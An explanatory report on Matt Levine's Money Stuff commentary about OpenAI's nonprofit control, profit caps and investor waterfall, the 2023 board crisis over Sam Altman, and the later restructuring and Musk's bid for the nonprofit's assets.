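# Matt Levine's Money Stuff on OpenAI's governance and the 2023 board crisis

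## What is Money Stuff, and how was OpenAI set up before November 2023?

Money Stuff is a finance newsletter that Matt Levine writes every weekday for Bloomberg Opinion. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has an unusual legal structure in which a charity controls a business that outsiders have invested billions of dollars in. In November 2023 the charity's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Levine explained the arrangement to readers who knew how companies work but had little reason to know about AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. He kept writing about it over the next two years, as OpenAI reorganised itself and its co-founder Elon Musk fought the changes.

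Before he became a Bloomberg columnist in 2013, Levine was a mergers and acquisitions lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, then spent four years at Goldman Sachs, where he structured and marketed equity derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on the price of a company's shares. By January 2024, Money Stuff had about 300,000 subscribers. Both earlier jobs show in his writing about OpenAI. A merger lawyer wants to know who has the legal power to make a decision, and a derivatives banker wants to know who gets paid how much in each possible outcome. At most companies, roughly the same people hold the power and stand to get the money, but that was not the case at OpenAI.

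### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI Inc. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The founding certificate also committed it to open-source its technology "when applicable" (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, 2024). A charity has no shareholders, so it cannot raise money by selling a stake in itself, and OpenAI's board concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for the work.

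In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, to get round this. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving the mission. The new company was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without running it. The nonprofit acted as general partner through a subsidiary, and investors and employees became limited partners. About 100 people worked at the company at the time.

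By 2023 the chain had grown longer, as Crouse (2025) describes in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The board of directors governed OpenAI Inc., the charity. The charity wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a managing company, which controlled a holding company owned by the charity, employees and investors. The holding company owned most of OpenAI Global LLC, the operating business in which Microsoft had its interest. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz identify the holding company as the 2019 partnership and add that OpenAI GP LLC also managed OpenAI Global LLC. The charity could therefore run the operating business directly through its own subsidiary, whatever its share of the profits.

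For most purposes, everything below the charity can be treated as one for-profit business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure* page, the nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit is now called OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation.

Microsoft supplied most of the money. It pledged $1 billion and cloud computing around the time of the 2019 change. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, it invested another $10 billion (Bass, 2023, *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*). People familiar with the agreement put the total commitment at up to $13 billion, according to a press report excerpted on the website OODA Loop.

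Employees also had a stake in OpenAI, in the form of "profit units" rather than stock. These were essentially rights to a share of future profits, as Victor and Woo describe in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. Staff could sell them for cash in tender offers, in which outside investors bought units from employees rather than from the company. One such sale in 2023 valued OpenAI at about $27 billion. By October 2023, OpenAI was negotiating another at $86 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. If the price of a unit moved with the valuation, units worth $1 million at the earlier price would be worth about $3.2 million at the later one. That sale was still pending when the board fired Altman.

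### Control rights and economic rights

A share of ordinary stock usually carries both a vote and a claim on profits. OpenAI separated the two. The nonprofit kept the control rights, which were the power to appoint directors, fire executives and decide what the company does. Investors and employees got only economic rights, a claim on the profits. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* likewise says that what people called OpenAI equity was not equity in the traditional sense.

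*How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reports that the venture capital firms Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia had bought their interests through tender offers. They were entitled to a cut of profits under a waterfall, a schedule that divides profits among claimants in successive layers, but none of them had a board seat. The investment documents that Mathews reviewed also did not appear to contain a "key man" clause, a common provision that gives investors some protection if a named executive leaves.

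Microsoft had far more money at stake but was in much the same legal position, and it had reasons to prefer that. Levine recalled in Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024) that OpenAI had once described Microsoft as a "minority owner" and then changed the wording to "minority economic interest", because even minority ownership could attract antitrust regulators.

In May 2025, in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, Levine described the arrangement with a "dumb simple model" in which a nonprofit controls OpenAI. A for-profit company employs the staff, raises the money, and builds and sells the AI models. Investors are entitled to different portions of the for-profit's future cash flows. This description leaves out the intermediate entities, but they matter little for understanding who could fire whom.

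The 2019 rules also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Mathews reported a stricter rule in 2023, under which no director could hold a stake. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write more cautiously that most of the directors who removed Altman were independent and had no stake, which fits the 2019 rules better.

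OpenAI said that only directors without a financial stake could decide on payouts to investors and employees. This considerably weakened investors' economic rights. An investor had a claim on a capped share of any profits, but only if the board chose to distribute them.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that later petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware over OpenAI's restructuring, argued that the nonprofit's priority was legally binding because the for-profit had rewritten its fiduciary duties (legal obligations to act in someone else's interest) by contract to put the mission first. The nonprofit also had full management control, so its board had the means to carry out that duty. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could hold the board to it.

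Legal control had a practical limit, however, because OpenAI could not replace Microsoft as a supplier, which gave Microsoft influence with or without a vote. OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres, as Mathews noted, quoting a colleague who thought this dependence amounted to handing Microsoft control without writing it down.

### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI called the for-profit a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment.

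An investor who put $1 million into that round could receive at most $100 million. If the stake's share of profits came to $40 million, the investor would keep all of it. If the share came to $250 million, the investor would get $100 million and the nonprofit would get the other $150 million. In options terms, the investor owned something like a stock and had given the nonprofit a call option on it, the right to all gains above the $100 million cap. The option would pay nothing unless the stake's share of profits exceeded the cap, but it could be worth a great deal if OpenAI's profits were enormous.

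OpenAI wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. If so, most of the value would lie above the cap on returns, making the cap the most important term in the documents. A sceptic could answer that investors didn't realistically hope for more than the cap allowed, since a hundredfold return is a huge success for a venture fund, and that the nonprofit would receive little until the caps were reached. By the figures in Money Stuff, its share below the caps was never more than 2 percent under the waterfall that governed Microsoft's money.

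The figure of 100 is also widely misunderstood, as it applied only to the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to fall, and Altman put the cap at "single digits" in 2021. Under a ninefold cap, the same $1 million could return at most $9 million. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. If such increases compound, a ninefold cap becomes about 22-fold after five years and about 56-fold after ten. A cap that rises this fast limits returns only if the investment outgrows it, so the reported change would have moved a good deal of potential value from the nonprofit back to investors.

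Financial journalists had noticed the cap well before the crisis. Axios' *How a Silicon Valley nonprofit became worth billions* (2023) explained it in January of that year with an example like the one above, and saw it as an attempt to offer venture capitalists large returns while claiming the moral high ground to attract researchers. Axios also objected that OpenAI's charter committed it to providing public goods, which, like GPS, anyone can use without paying a licence fee, and that a company that gives its product away has little profit to cap or share. The article concluded that OpenAI was "a very valuable for-profit company" and called the nonprofit an "arm" that would collect the excess returns. This was a reasonable summary for a reader interested in valuation, but it did not mention that the nonprofit's board was in charge and could act against the investors' wishes.

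### "In the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI itself had given investors that hint in writing. In the operating agreement of OpenAI Global LLC, which Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote, it advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it may be hard to know what role money will play once AGI exists. The paperwork that investors and employees had signed since 2019 had a similar notice in a large purple box at the front.

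Part of this is ordinary caution. Young companies routinely warn investors that they could lose everything, and investors who have signed such a warning will find it hard to argue later that they were misled. But OpenAI went further, telling investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to generate a profit, that it had no obligation to make one, and that it could put all of its cash flow back into research.

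The agreement set an order of priority because OpenAI had put a business with investors under a charity's board. Directors of an ordinary company can expect trouble from shareholders if they deliberately give up profits, but a charity's directors owe their duties to the charity and its purposes, and may have to do exactly that. Without a stated order, OpenAI's directors could have been sued whether they favored the investors or the charity. Because the agreement set the order before any money arrived, investors who disliked it could decline to invest.

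The remark about money after AGI is harder to explain as legal drafting, and OpenAI may have meant it. If machines could do most of the work that people now get paid for, wages, prices and ownership might change so much that nobody can predict what a large payout would buy. Levine enjoyed this remark more than any other sentence in the documents. In October 2024 he wrote in Money Stuff that it gave him "physical pain" never to have told a Goldman client not to worry about a derivative's valuation for that kind of reason. He called the remark "an absolutely perfect thing to write in a financial model."

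Investors do not seem to have followed the advice to treat their investment as a donation. Donors do not usually negotiate a price, but by October 2023 investors were negotiating over OpenAI units at more than three times the valuation of the previous sale. They may have thought that a conflict between mission and profit was unlikely, or that the board would give way if one arose.

### "We will create God and then ask it for money"

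In *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (15 October 2025), Levine quoted a 2019 interview in which Altman admitted that OpenAI had never made any revenue, had no plans to make any and had no idea how it might. Altman said OpenAI had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman conceded that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, the television comedy about start-ups.

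On 1 December 2025, in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users*, Levine described the plan in three steps. OpenAI would build an artificial superintelligence, ask it how to make money, and do what it suggested. "We will create God and then ask it for money," he wrote, "as I put it." The phrase "as I put it" shows that the line is his own, not Altman's, and that he had used it before, most likely in the October column he refers to in his next sentence.

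Altman spoke of a generally intelligent system, not a superintelligence or a deity, but the joke is otherwise close to the record. OpenAI's 2019 announcement said of creating a return for investors: "we hope to figure that out only once we've created safe AGI." The joke also makes the rest of the paperwork easier to follow. If the plan worked, the returns would be so large that even a hundredfold cap would leave most of them to the nonprofit. If it failed, the investors would have made something like a donation.

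It was out of date as a description of the business by 2023, when OpenAI was already selling its models to consumers and companies. Levine knew this and played on the contrast in his columns of late 2025. By then OpenAI was apparently moving into advertising, affiliate shopping links and pornography, and he joked that a language model trained on the internet would come up with the same thing if asked for a business plan.

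Levine made all of these remarks after the crisis. No column of his about OpenAI's structure from 2019 to early November 2023 has turned up, not even on Microsoft's investment of January 2023, though one may exist because much of his archive is paywalled. The software developer Simon Willison did quote a passage by Levine on AI and shareholder lawsuits on his blog on 3 May 2023. Levine thought it far-fetched for shareholders to sue a company for failing to warn them, months earlier, that AI would hurt its business, because ChatGPT had arrived so suddenly. But now everyone was "on notice", he wrote, and a company that gave no warning and then suffered the damage would get sued. The passage treats AI as a risk for managers to disclose to shareholders. OpenAI's investors had received and signed an unusually frank disclosure, and Levine was writing about their position by 20 November 2023, the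 Monday after the board fired Altman.

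## How did Levine explain the firing and return of Sam Altman?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Tsai 2023, *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*). Greg Brockman, a co-founder, lost the chairmanship and quit. Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed, and the board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman on Sunday evening. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had fired him, said publicly that he regretted it (Hetzner and Ivanova 2023). Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. By Wednesday 22 November Sutskever and two outside directors,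 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were off the board.

### The board's rights and the investors' money

Levine's column "Who Controls OpenAI?" appeared on the Monday after the firing, while the staff were threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. A chart on OpenAI's website seemed to answer the question, because it showed the nonprofit and its board at the top of the chain of control over the operating business.

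Levine gave his readers a "slightly annotated" version of this chart. Gruber (2023), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thought it was the funniest and truest answer to the question of who really controlled OpenAI, and told readers to look at it themselves rather than spoil the joke. His own answer was that the board had wrongly thought it was in control. The joke was presumably that the official lines of authority did not match who was getting their way that week.

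"The board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none", Levine wrote. "But they have the money." Aspan (2023) quoted the passage the next day in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*. Levine argued that the board could keep running OpenAI forever, in the technical sense of controlling the relevant legal entities, but he asked what the point would be if everyone had left to work for Altman at Microsoft.

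The value of control depends on what a company owns. If all of an oil company's engineers resign, its directors still have the oil field and can hire other engineers. OpenAI's directors would have kept the code, the models and the name, but they would have needed researchers to improve the models and Microsoft's data centres to run them. The words Aspan quotes from Levine support the claim that Microsoft could make the board's control nearly worthless, but could not use that control itself, for example by appointing a chief executive. Aspan made the stronger claim that Levine meant Microsoft had implicit control over OpenAI.

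Levine also imagined a future in which the control rights worked exactly as written. In the passage that Willison (2023) posted on his blog that Monday, the investors wail and gnash their teeth, but they have agreed to the terms and have "no legal recourse". The new chief executive and the board write them a cheque for their capped return, say "bye", and go back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. A benign superintelligence then solves all of humanity's problems, nobody needs any Microsoft products, and capitalism comes to an end.

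The story depends on a real consequence of the cap. An ordinary shareholder has a claim on profits for as long as the company exists, but a capped investor's claim ends once the investor has received the maximum, just as a bank's claim ends when a loan is repaid. Because the investor also has no vote, it would then have no further connection with OpenAI.

The board of November 2023 was in a much weaker position than the board in Levine's story. In the story, OpenAI has a machine that can do everything, so it no longer needs Microsoft's computers or several hundred researchers, and its investors have nothing left to withhold. The real directors fired Altman long before that point, when OpenAI still needed the computers and the researchers. An investor who took Levine's ending seriously would also have a reason to use its influence early, because it would lose its bargaining power once the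 machine worked.

### The staff against the board

In Tuesday's column, under the heading "OpenAI: Nonprofit governance", Levine left out the investors and treated OpenAI as a charity having trouble with its staff. A charity's employees answer to its board, but the board has no shareholders above it and owes its main duties to the mission. The employees usually care more about that mission than the directors do, because they work on it all day, while the directors have other jobs and meet only occasionally. But employees also have rent and student loans to pay. When the mission conflicts with the conditions of the job, the directors, who are more comfortable, may be the ones who side with the mission.

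Levine's everyday example was a charity for homeless people that must decide whether to spend its next dollar on food or on salaries. He also cited the journalist Ryan Grim's reporting on progressive advocacy groups after the killing of George Floyd. Leaders of those groups complained that employees were passing off ordinary workplace grievances as social justice, and employees complained that managers exploited their devotion to the cause. Levine called this a standard story of agency costs, which it is the board's job to manage. These are the losses that arise when people hired to pursue a goal have their own interests.

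At OpenAI, the competing interest was partly the work itself. Levine paraphrased the mission as "build AI, but not too much of it, or too quickly, or too commercially." To build artificial general intelligence first, the nonprofit had to hire talented, driven people, who would probably be more enthusiastic about AI than the mission called for. It could instead hire people who were very nervous about the technology, but they probably wouldn't build it first. So the board would hire the enthusiasts and supervise them. The researchers would find this maddening, because outsiders who didn't understand the work would be telling them to slow down just as it was going well.

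The conflict was sharper than it would be at a homeless charity because OpenAI's employees could earn millions of dollars a year and were about to be able to sell their stakes at an $86 billion valuation. If the board stopped the work for the sake of the mission, it would also wipe out much of the employees' wealth. Levine conceded that this might be noble of the directors, but found it "rough on the staff".

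The employees' letter accused the board of telling OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine answered "Yes!" and argued that the mission was to build AGI only if it was safe. In his view, if OpenAI had built an unsafe AI, the right course would be to "delete the code and burn down the building". He argued that the directors had to hold that power because the staff, who were there to do the work, would be too conflicted to destroy it.

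Levine did not think this made the board right. He called the directors "outside kibbitzers", people who offer unwanted advice from the sidelines, and guessed that he would "bet on the staff being right". He also doubted that destroying OpenAI would prevent a rogue AI, since competitors would gleefully hire its staff. A charity can usually replace its directors more easily than its employees. Directors at many charities at least give or raise money, but he noted that OpenAI's did not.

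The point about competitors weakens the board's case more than Levine acknowledges in his brief aside. If closing OpenAI only moved its researchers to an employer not controlled by a charity, even a director who cared only about safety and was certain the work was dangerous would have reason to hesitate. Deleting a particular model might still be worthwhile, but destroying the company would be harder to justify. By that Tuesday, Microsoft had already offered jobs to the employees who would have lost theirs.

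### The "practical veto"

A week after Altman's return, *The Robots Will Insider Trade* (Levine, 2023) compared the board that had fired him with the one taking shape. Levine cited a report in The Information that the new board would still be fairly "nonprofit-y" and have no investor representatives. But investors had found the old board unpredictable, and he expected the new one to be somewhat more constrained by their interests. Its members would worry that the company might "vanish in a puff of smoke". He concluded that investors could manage without a seat, because the crisis suggested that they already had "a practical veto over the board's biggest decisions".

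This kind of veto influences the board even if nobody uses it. Directors who have seen what happened to their predecessors will avoid decisions likely to provoke the same reaction, and they can sincerely believe they are serving the charity when they do. The influence may hardly show in day-to-day matters. It would matter most if the board ever concluded that OpenAI had to stop building something valuable, the decision nonprofit control was supposed to make possible.

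Many people summed up the week by saying that the money had won. Levine's nearest equivalent was "But they have the money", a comment on a fight that was still going on. The phrase "the money won" is not in his columns of 21 or 29 November, or in the published quotations from his column of the 20th. "Looks like the money won" is from Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Fortune's newsletter of 22 November. Aspan's article had a similar headline a day earlier, as did Charlie Warzel's article in The Atlantic, "The Money Always Wins". *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, cites Warzel's article in its account of the firing.

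Levine was also claiming less than some of those who used the phrase. In *In AI, capital wins again*, Pistor (2023), a law professor at Columbia, thought the outcome almost inevitable: if states cannot protect their citizens from capital, a small nonprofit with a few well-meaning directors "never stood a chance". She was describing how capital overrides public purposes in general, whereas Levine traced the veto to OpenAI's dependence on people and money that could leave. A charity with a large endowment and a staff content to work for ordinary wages would be much less exposed to such a veto.

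The terms of Altman's return were only a partial victory for him and Microsoft. The new three-member board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, who had been on the board that fired Altman. Altman had no seat at first and, Meyer noted, faced an internal investigation. Meyer still expected Microsoft to gain a much bigger role in OpenAI's decisions, because both Microsoft and Altman wanted seats when the board expanded.

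### What the witnesses said about the firing

Levine wrote his first columns with very little information about why the board had fired Altman. On the Monday, he guessed that the board "apparently" felt Altman was commercialising products like ChatGPT too aggressively, and worried that this raised the risk of a rogue AI. Tynan quoted this guess in *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy*. In its own statement, the board had complained of a lack of candour and had not mentioned the speed of commercialisation. Former directors gave the same reason when they testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

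In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" to do with Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised that nobody had told her, they wrote, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

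Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He presented it in a 52-page document, written at the board's request, that also accused Altman of pitting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

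Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", California Insider reported. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The jury rejected Musk's suit over OpenAI's turn towards profit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle whether the board had good reason to fire Altman. Toner and Sutskever each had their own decision to defend, but Sutskever's evidence deserves more weight because his stake in OpenAI, which he put at about $7 billion, gave him a strong financial reason not to harm the company.

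On this evidence, Levine's guess about commercialisation was at best incomplete. It was not entirely wrong, because a board cannot supervise safety if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. A director could object to that without having any opinion on how fast AI should advance.

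The agency-cost argument therefore still holds, but the witnesses described a different agency problem from the one Levine imagined. He pictured directors who look at the research, find it too dangerous and overrule the researchers. According to the witnesses, the directors could not be sure that they were seeing what they needed to see. This is an older agency problem, in which the people who hire a manager depend on that manager for much of what they know about the business.

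Levine's division between knowledgeable insiders and worried outsiders is less convincing. He pointed out that the three outside directors were a majority of those who voted to remove Altman. The fourth vote came from Sutskever, one of OpenAI's most respected scientists. Sutskever also wrote the case against Altman and had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing him. Levine was inclined to bet on the staff because they knew what they were talking about, but some of the people who knew most about Altman's management had taken their complaints to the board.

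Levine's defence of destroying the company is still correct in principle, but it fits a quarrel over candour badly, because directors who distrust a chief executive need only appoint a new one. Sutskever's testimony does suggest a milder meaning for the disputed phrase. He confirmed that after the firing the remaining directors met Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "not excited" by the idea. But a charity may reasonably hand over its business if it believes that another organisation will serve its purpose better, and OpenAI could have disappeared as a separate company with its code intact.

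By 29 November, Levine had moved towards an explanation based on trust. Responding to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein on the directors' motives, he joked that their fight with Altman was a metaphorical fight about AI safety, because they feared someone cleverer than themselves whom they could not fully control. The directors in the joke think that Altman has "done nothing wrong so far", whereas Toner and Sutskever were complaining about things they believed he had already done.

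### Money or loyalty

Investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, worked to get Altman back, but they had no votes. The threat of mass resignation pressured the directors more directly, and Sutskever's change of mind is the best evidence of its effect. He testified that he signed the staff's letter to try to save the company from destruction. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know that Microsoft planned to take in Altman and other employees. The danger to OpenAI seems to have moved him more than Microsoft's offer did.

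The threat would have been harder to carry out without Microsoft. Researchers this good could have found work anywhere, but Microsoft offered to hire them together, under the same boss, and almost at once. Some of them may have been bluffing. A 2023 press headline in the writer Gwern's online bibliography reads "OpenAI Employees Really, Really Did Not Want to Go Work for Microsoft". If most employees felt that way, a more stubborn board might have called their bluff, at the risk of losing everyone.

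The letter also doesn't prove that the staff were loyal to Altman. Many of those who signed owned stakes, and the firing had put the pending sale in danger, so an employee could have signed out of admiration for Altman or to protect a payout. The staff probably decided the outcome, since the board could not run OpenAI without them, but Microsoft's money gave them somewhere else to work and their stakes gave them a reason to want Altman back.

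Microsoft's influence may have gone further than the veto Levine described. According to California Insider, Altman's conditions for returning included the removal of the original board and Nadella's approval of the new one. If Nadella approved the new directors, Microsoft had a say in who sat on the board, as well as the power to discourage some of its decisions.

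## What did he say about OpenAI's restructuring and Elon Musk's challenges to it?

By October 2024 OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a more typical company with ordinary stock. Investors had just valued it at $157 billion. Microsoft, the largest of them, had put in $13.75 billion for a share of profits that varied with how large the profits were. To swap that claim for stock, the two companies had to agree on a single ownership percentage. Levine discussed this problem in "Who Owns OpenAI?" on 21 October 2024.

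### Microsoft's variable share

Money Stuff took the terms of the waterfall from The Wall Street Journal. The first $194 million of profit went to earlier investors, and Microsoft got none of it. Microsoft got 75 percent of the next $17.3 billion, and employees and the earlier investors shared the rest. After that, Microsoft's share dropped to 49 percent, with 41 percent for employees, 8 percent for other investors and 2 percent for the nonprofit. Once Microsoft reached its cap, the nonprofit got all the remaining profit, so it held the residual claim.

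Levine did not know Microsoft's cap, so he assumed it was 10 times Microsoft's investment, or $137.5 billion. The 75 percent layer would supply about $13 billion of that, and the next layer would supply the other $124.5 billion. Because Microsoft would get 49 cents of each dollar in that next layer, OpenAI would need to earn another $254 billion of profit. Microsoft would therefore reach its cap when OpenAI's lifetime profits came to about $272 billion.

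Levine calculated Microsoft's share at several levels of profit, but not the nonprofit's. The nonprofit column and the entire $500 billion row in the table were calculated for this report from his figures.

| OpenAI's lifetime profits | Microsoft's share | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 73.5% | 0% |
| $157 billion | 51.8% | 1.8% |
| $500 billion | 27.5% | 47% |
| $1 trillion | 13.75% | 73% |

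Microsoft and OpenAI had each hired an investment bank to help settle what percentage of the stock Microsoft would get. Levine expected Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, to argue that OpenAI's profits would be fairly small, so Microsoft should get about 75 percent. He expected Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, to argue that profits would be astronomical and that Microsoft should be happy with 10 percent. He added in a footnote that Goldman could also argue the opposite, that OpenAI might never make any profit, since Microsoft had no claim on the first $194 million.

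Goldman's optimistic argument would also have been awkward for OpenAI for a reason the column does not discuss. A profit forecast high enough to limit Microsoft to 10 percent would have made the nonprofit's reported stake look very low. On Levine's figures, Microsoft's share falls to 10 percent only when profits reach about $1.4 trillion, at which point the nonprofit would get about 81 percent. But Levine quoted a report in The Information that the nonprofit would receive "at least a 25% stake".

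Levine called the maths that gave the nonprofit 1.8 percent "very crude". It treats OpenAI's $157 billion valuation as one certain outcome, when a valuation is an average over many possible futures. If OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of making $1.57 trillion and would otherwise make nothing, the average would still be $157 billion. But Microsoft's claim would be worth about 9 percent of that and the nonprofit's about 83 percent, because profits in the one successful future would far exceed the cap. This example is extreme and ignores that the nonprofit would wait longest for its money. Still, the less certain OpenAI's future was, the more the nonprofit's residual claim was worth.

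Levine also pointed out that OpenAI could have become an ordinary for-profit without converting anyone's claim into stock, and kept paying Microsoft through the waterfall. But new shareholders would then have had to value Microsoft's "weird claim" before they could value their own stock, which would have made the stock harder to sell. He assumed that if the bankers calculated a 54 percent stake for Microsoft, they would round it down to 49 to avoid trouble with antitrust regulators.

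### The cap in the trial record

Microsoft's actual cap became public in May 2026, when Nadella testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the "target redemption amount", the total at which OpenAI would have paid off Microsoft's claim, at $92 billion, about seven times Microsoft's $13 billion investment (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella confirmed the figures but told Musk's lawyer that he might as well write "zero" or "negative" next to the 92, because Microsoft could have lost everything.

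Levine's assumed cap was therefore about 50 percent too high, but he was nearly exact about how much OpenAI had to make before the nonprofit would collect all further profits. His figure was $272 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk's side, said OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay off every capped claim. The two figures are close partly by luck. At 49 cents on the dollar, Microsoft would have reached its actual cap of $92 billion when profits were only about $179 billion. Levine's model gives the nonprofit everything after Microsoft reaches its cap, which leaves out the money still owed to other investors and employees, but his high guess for Microsoft happened to make up for this. Zvi Mowshowitz later used the $272 billion figure in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* to argue that the nonprofit had given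 up most of OpenAI's future profits.

The University of Michigan held one of those other claims. It had invested $20 million, and a trial exhibit listed its target redemption amount as $2 billion. That was the most the university could receive, and only if OpenAI made enough profit, though The Next Web described it as a hundred-to-one return.

The nonprofit also had a capped claim, for $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the residual claim, which was the nonprofit's main asset. His argument about the annual increases was better. The memo showed Microsoft's cap rising by 20 percent a year from 2025, as press reports had suggested in 2023, and he pointed out that such increases came out of the nonprofit's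 residual. If every claim grew at that rate and OpenAI paid none of them off, the profits needed before the nonprofit received its residual would reach about $680 billion after five years and $1.7 trillion after ten.

### Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets

OpenAI also had to decide how much to pay the nonprofit, which would have given up control under the plan at the time. On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's operating assets, in a letter of intent with a deadline of 10 May (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline*). A charity has no shareholders who could sell it, so Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* treated the offer as a bid for what the nonprofit owned, namely control of the for-profit and all profits above the caps.

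Levine's column the next day, *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI*, began with Musk's purchase of Twitter for about $44 billion in 2022. Twitter's directors and their bankers had discussed "exactly one question", whether Musk's offer was more than the company was worth otherwise. They concluded that shareholders would not do better and took the deal. Many of Twitter's employees and users were sad about the takeover, which Levine called "a mixed bag" for them.

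A charity's board also has to consider what happens after a sale. Shareholders who sell a company for cash no longer need to care what the buyer does with it. OpenAI's nonprofit would still have had its mission, so its directors had to decide whether $97 billion would serve that mission better than control of the company did. A director who thought that whoever built AGI first would shape how it was used could reasonably refuse almost any price, particularly from Musk, who owned a competing AI company, xAI.

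The price still mattered, because OpenAI's own plan also required the nonprofit to give up control. A charity that gives up something valuable should get a fair price for it, and state attorneys general can object if it does not. Obsolete compared Musk's offer with a reported $30 billion for the nonprofit's stake under OpenAI's plan. Before the bid, OpenAI could support a low figure with forecasts and bankers' models. Afterwards, the directors would have had to explain accepting less than a third of what an outsider had offered in cash. The bid came to 62 percent of OpenAI's last valuation, whereas Levine's waterfall gave the nonprofit 1.8 percent at that valuation. The gap came partly from the value of a claim on very large profits and partly from the value of control, which the waterfall does not measure.

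Altman turned the offer down on Twitter within hours and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead. 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* said this was probably a legal mistake, because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, acting at arm's length from the company Altman ran. The podcast considered possible grounds for the board to refuse, such as doubts about Musk's financing or antitrust problems over xAI, and found none clearly sound. The board rejected the bid four days after it was made.

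### What the 2025 restructuring changed

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, and its investors would hold ordinary stock. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The decision also eased the problem Musk had created, because the nonprofit was keeping control and no longer needed to be paid for it.

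Levine's "OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal" appeared the next day. In his simple model, OpenAI was keeping the nonprofit in control but replacing the way future cash flows were divided. Levine also noted that "until recently" every investor's cash flows had been capped, so some newer investments had already been made on different terms.

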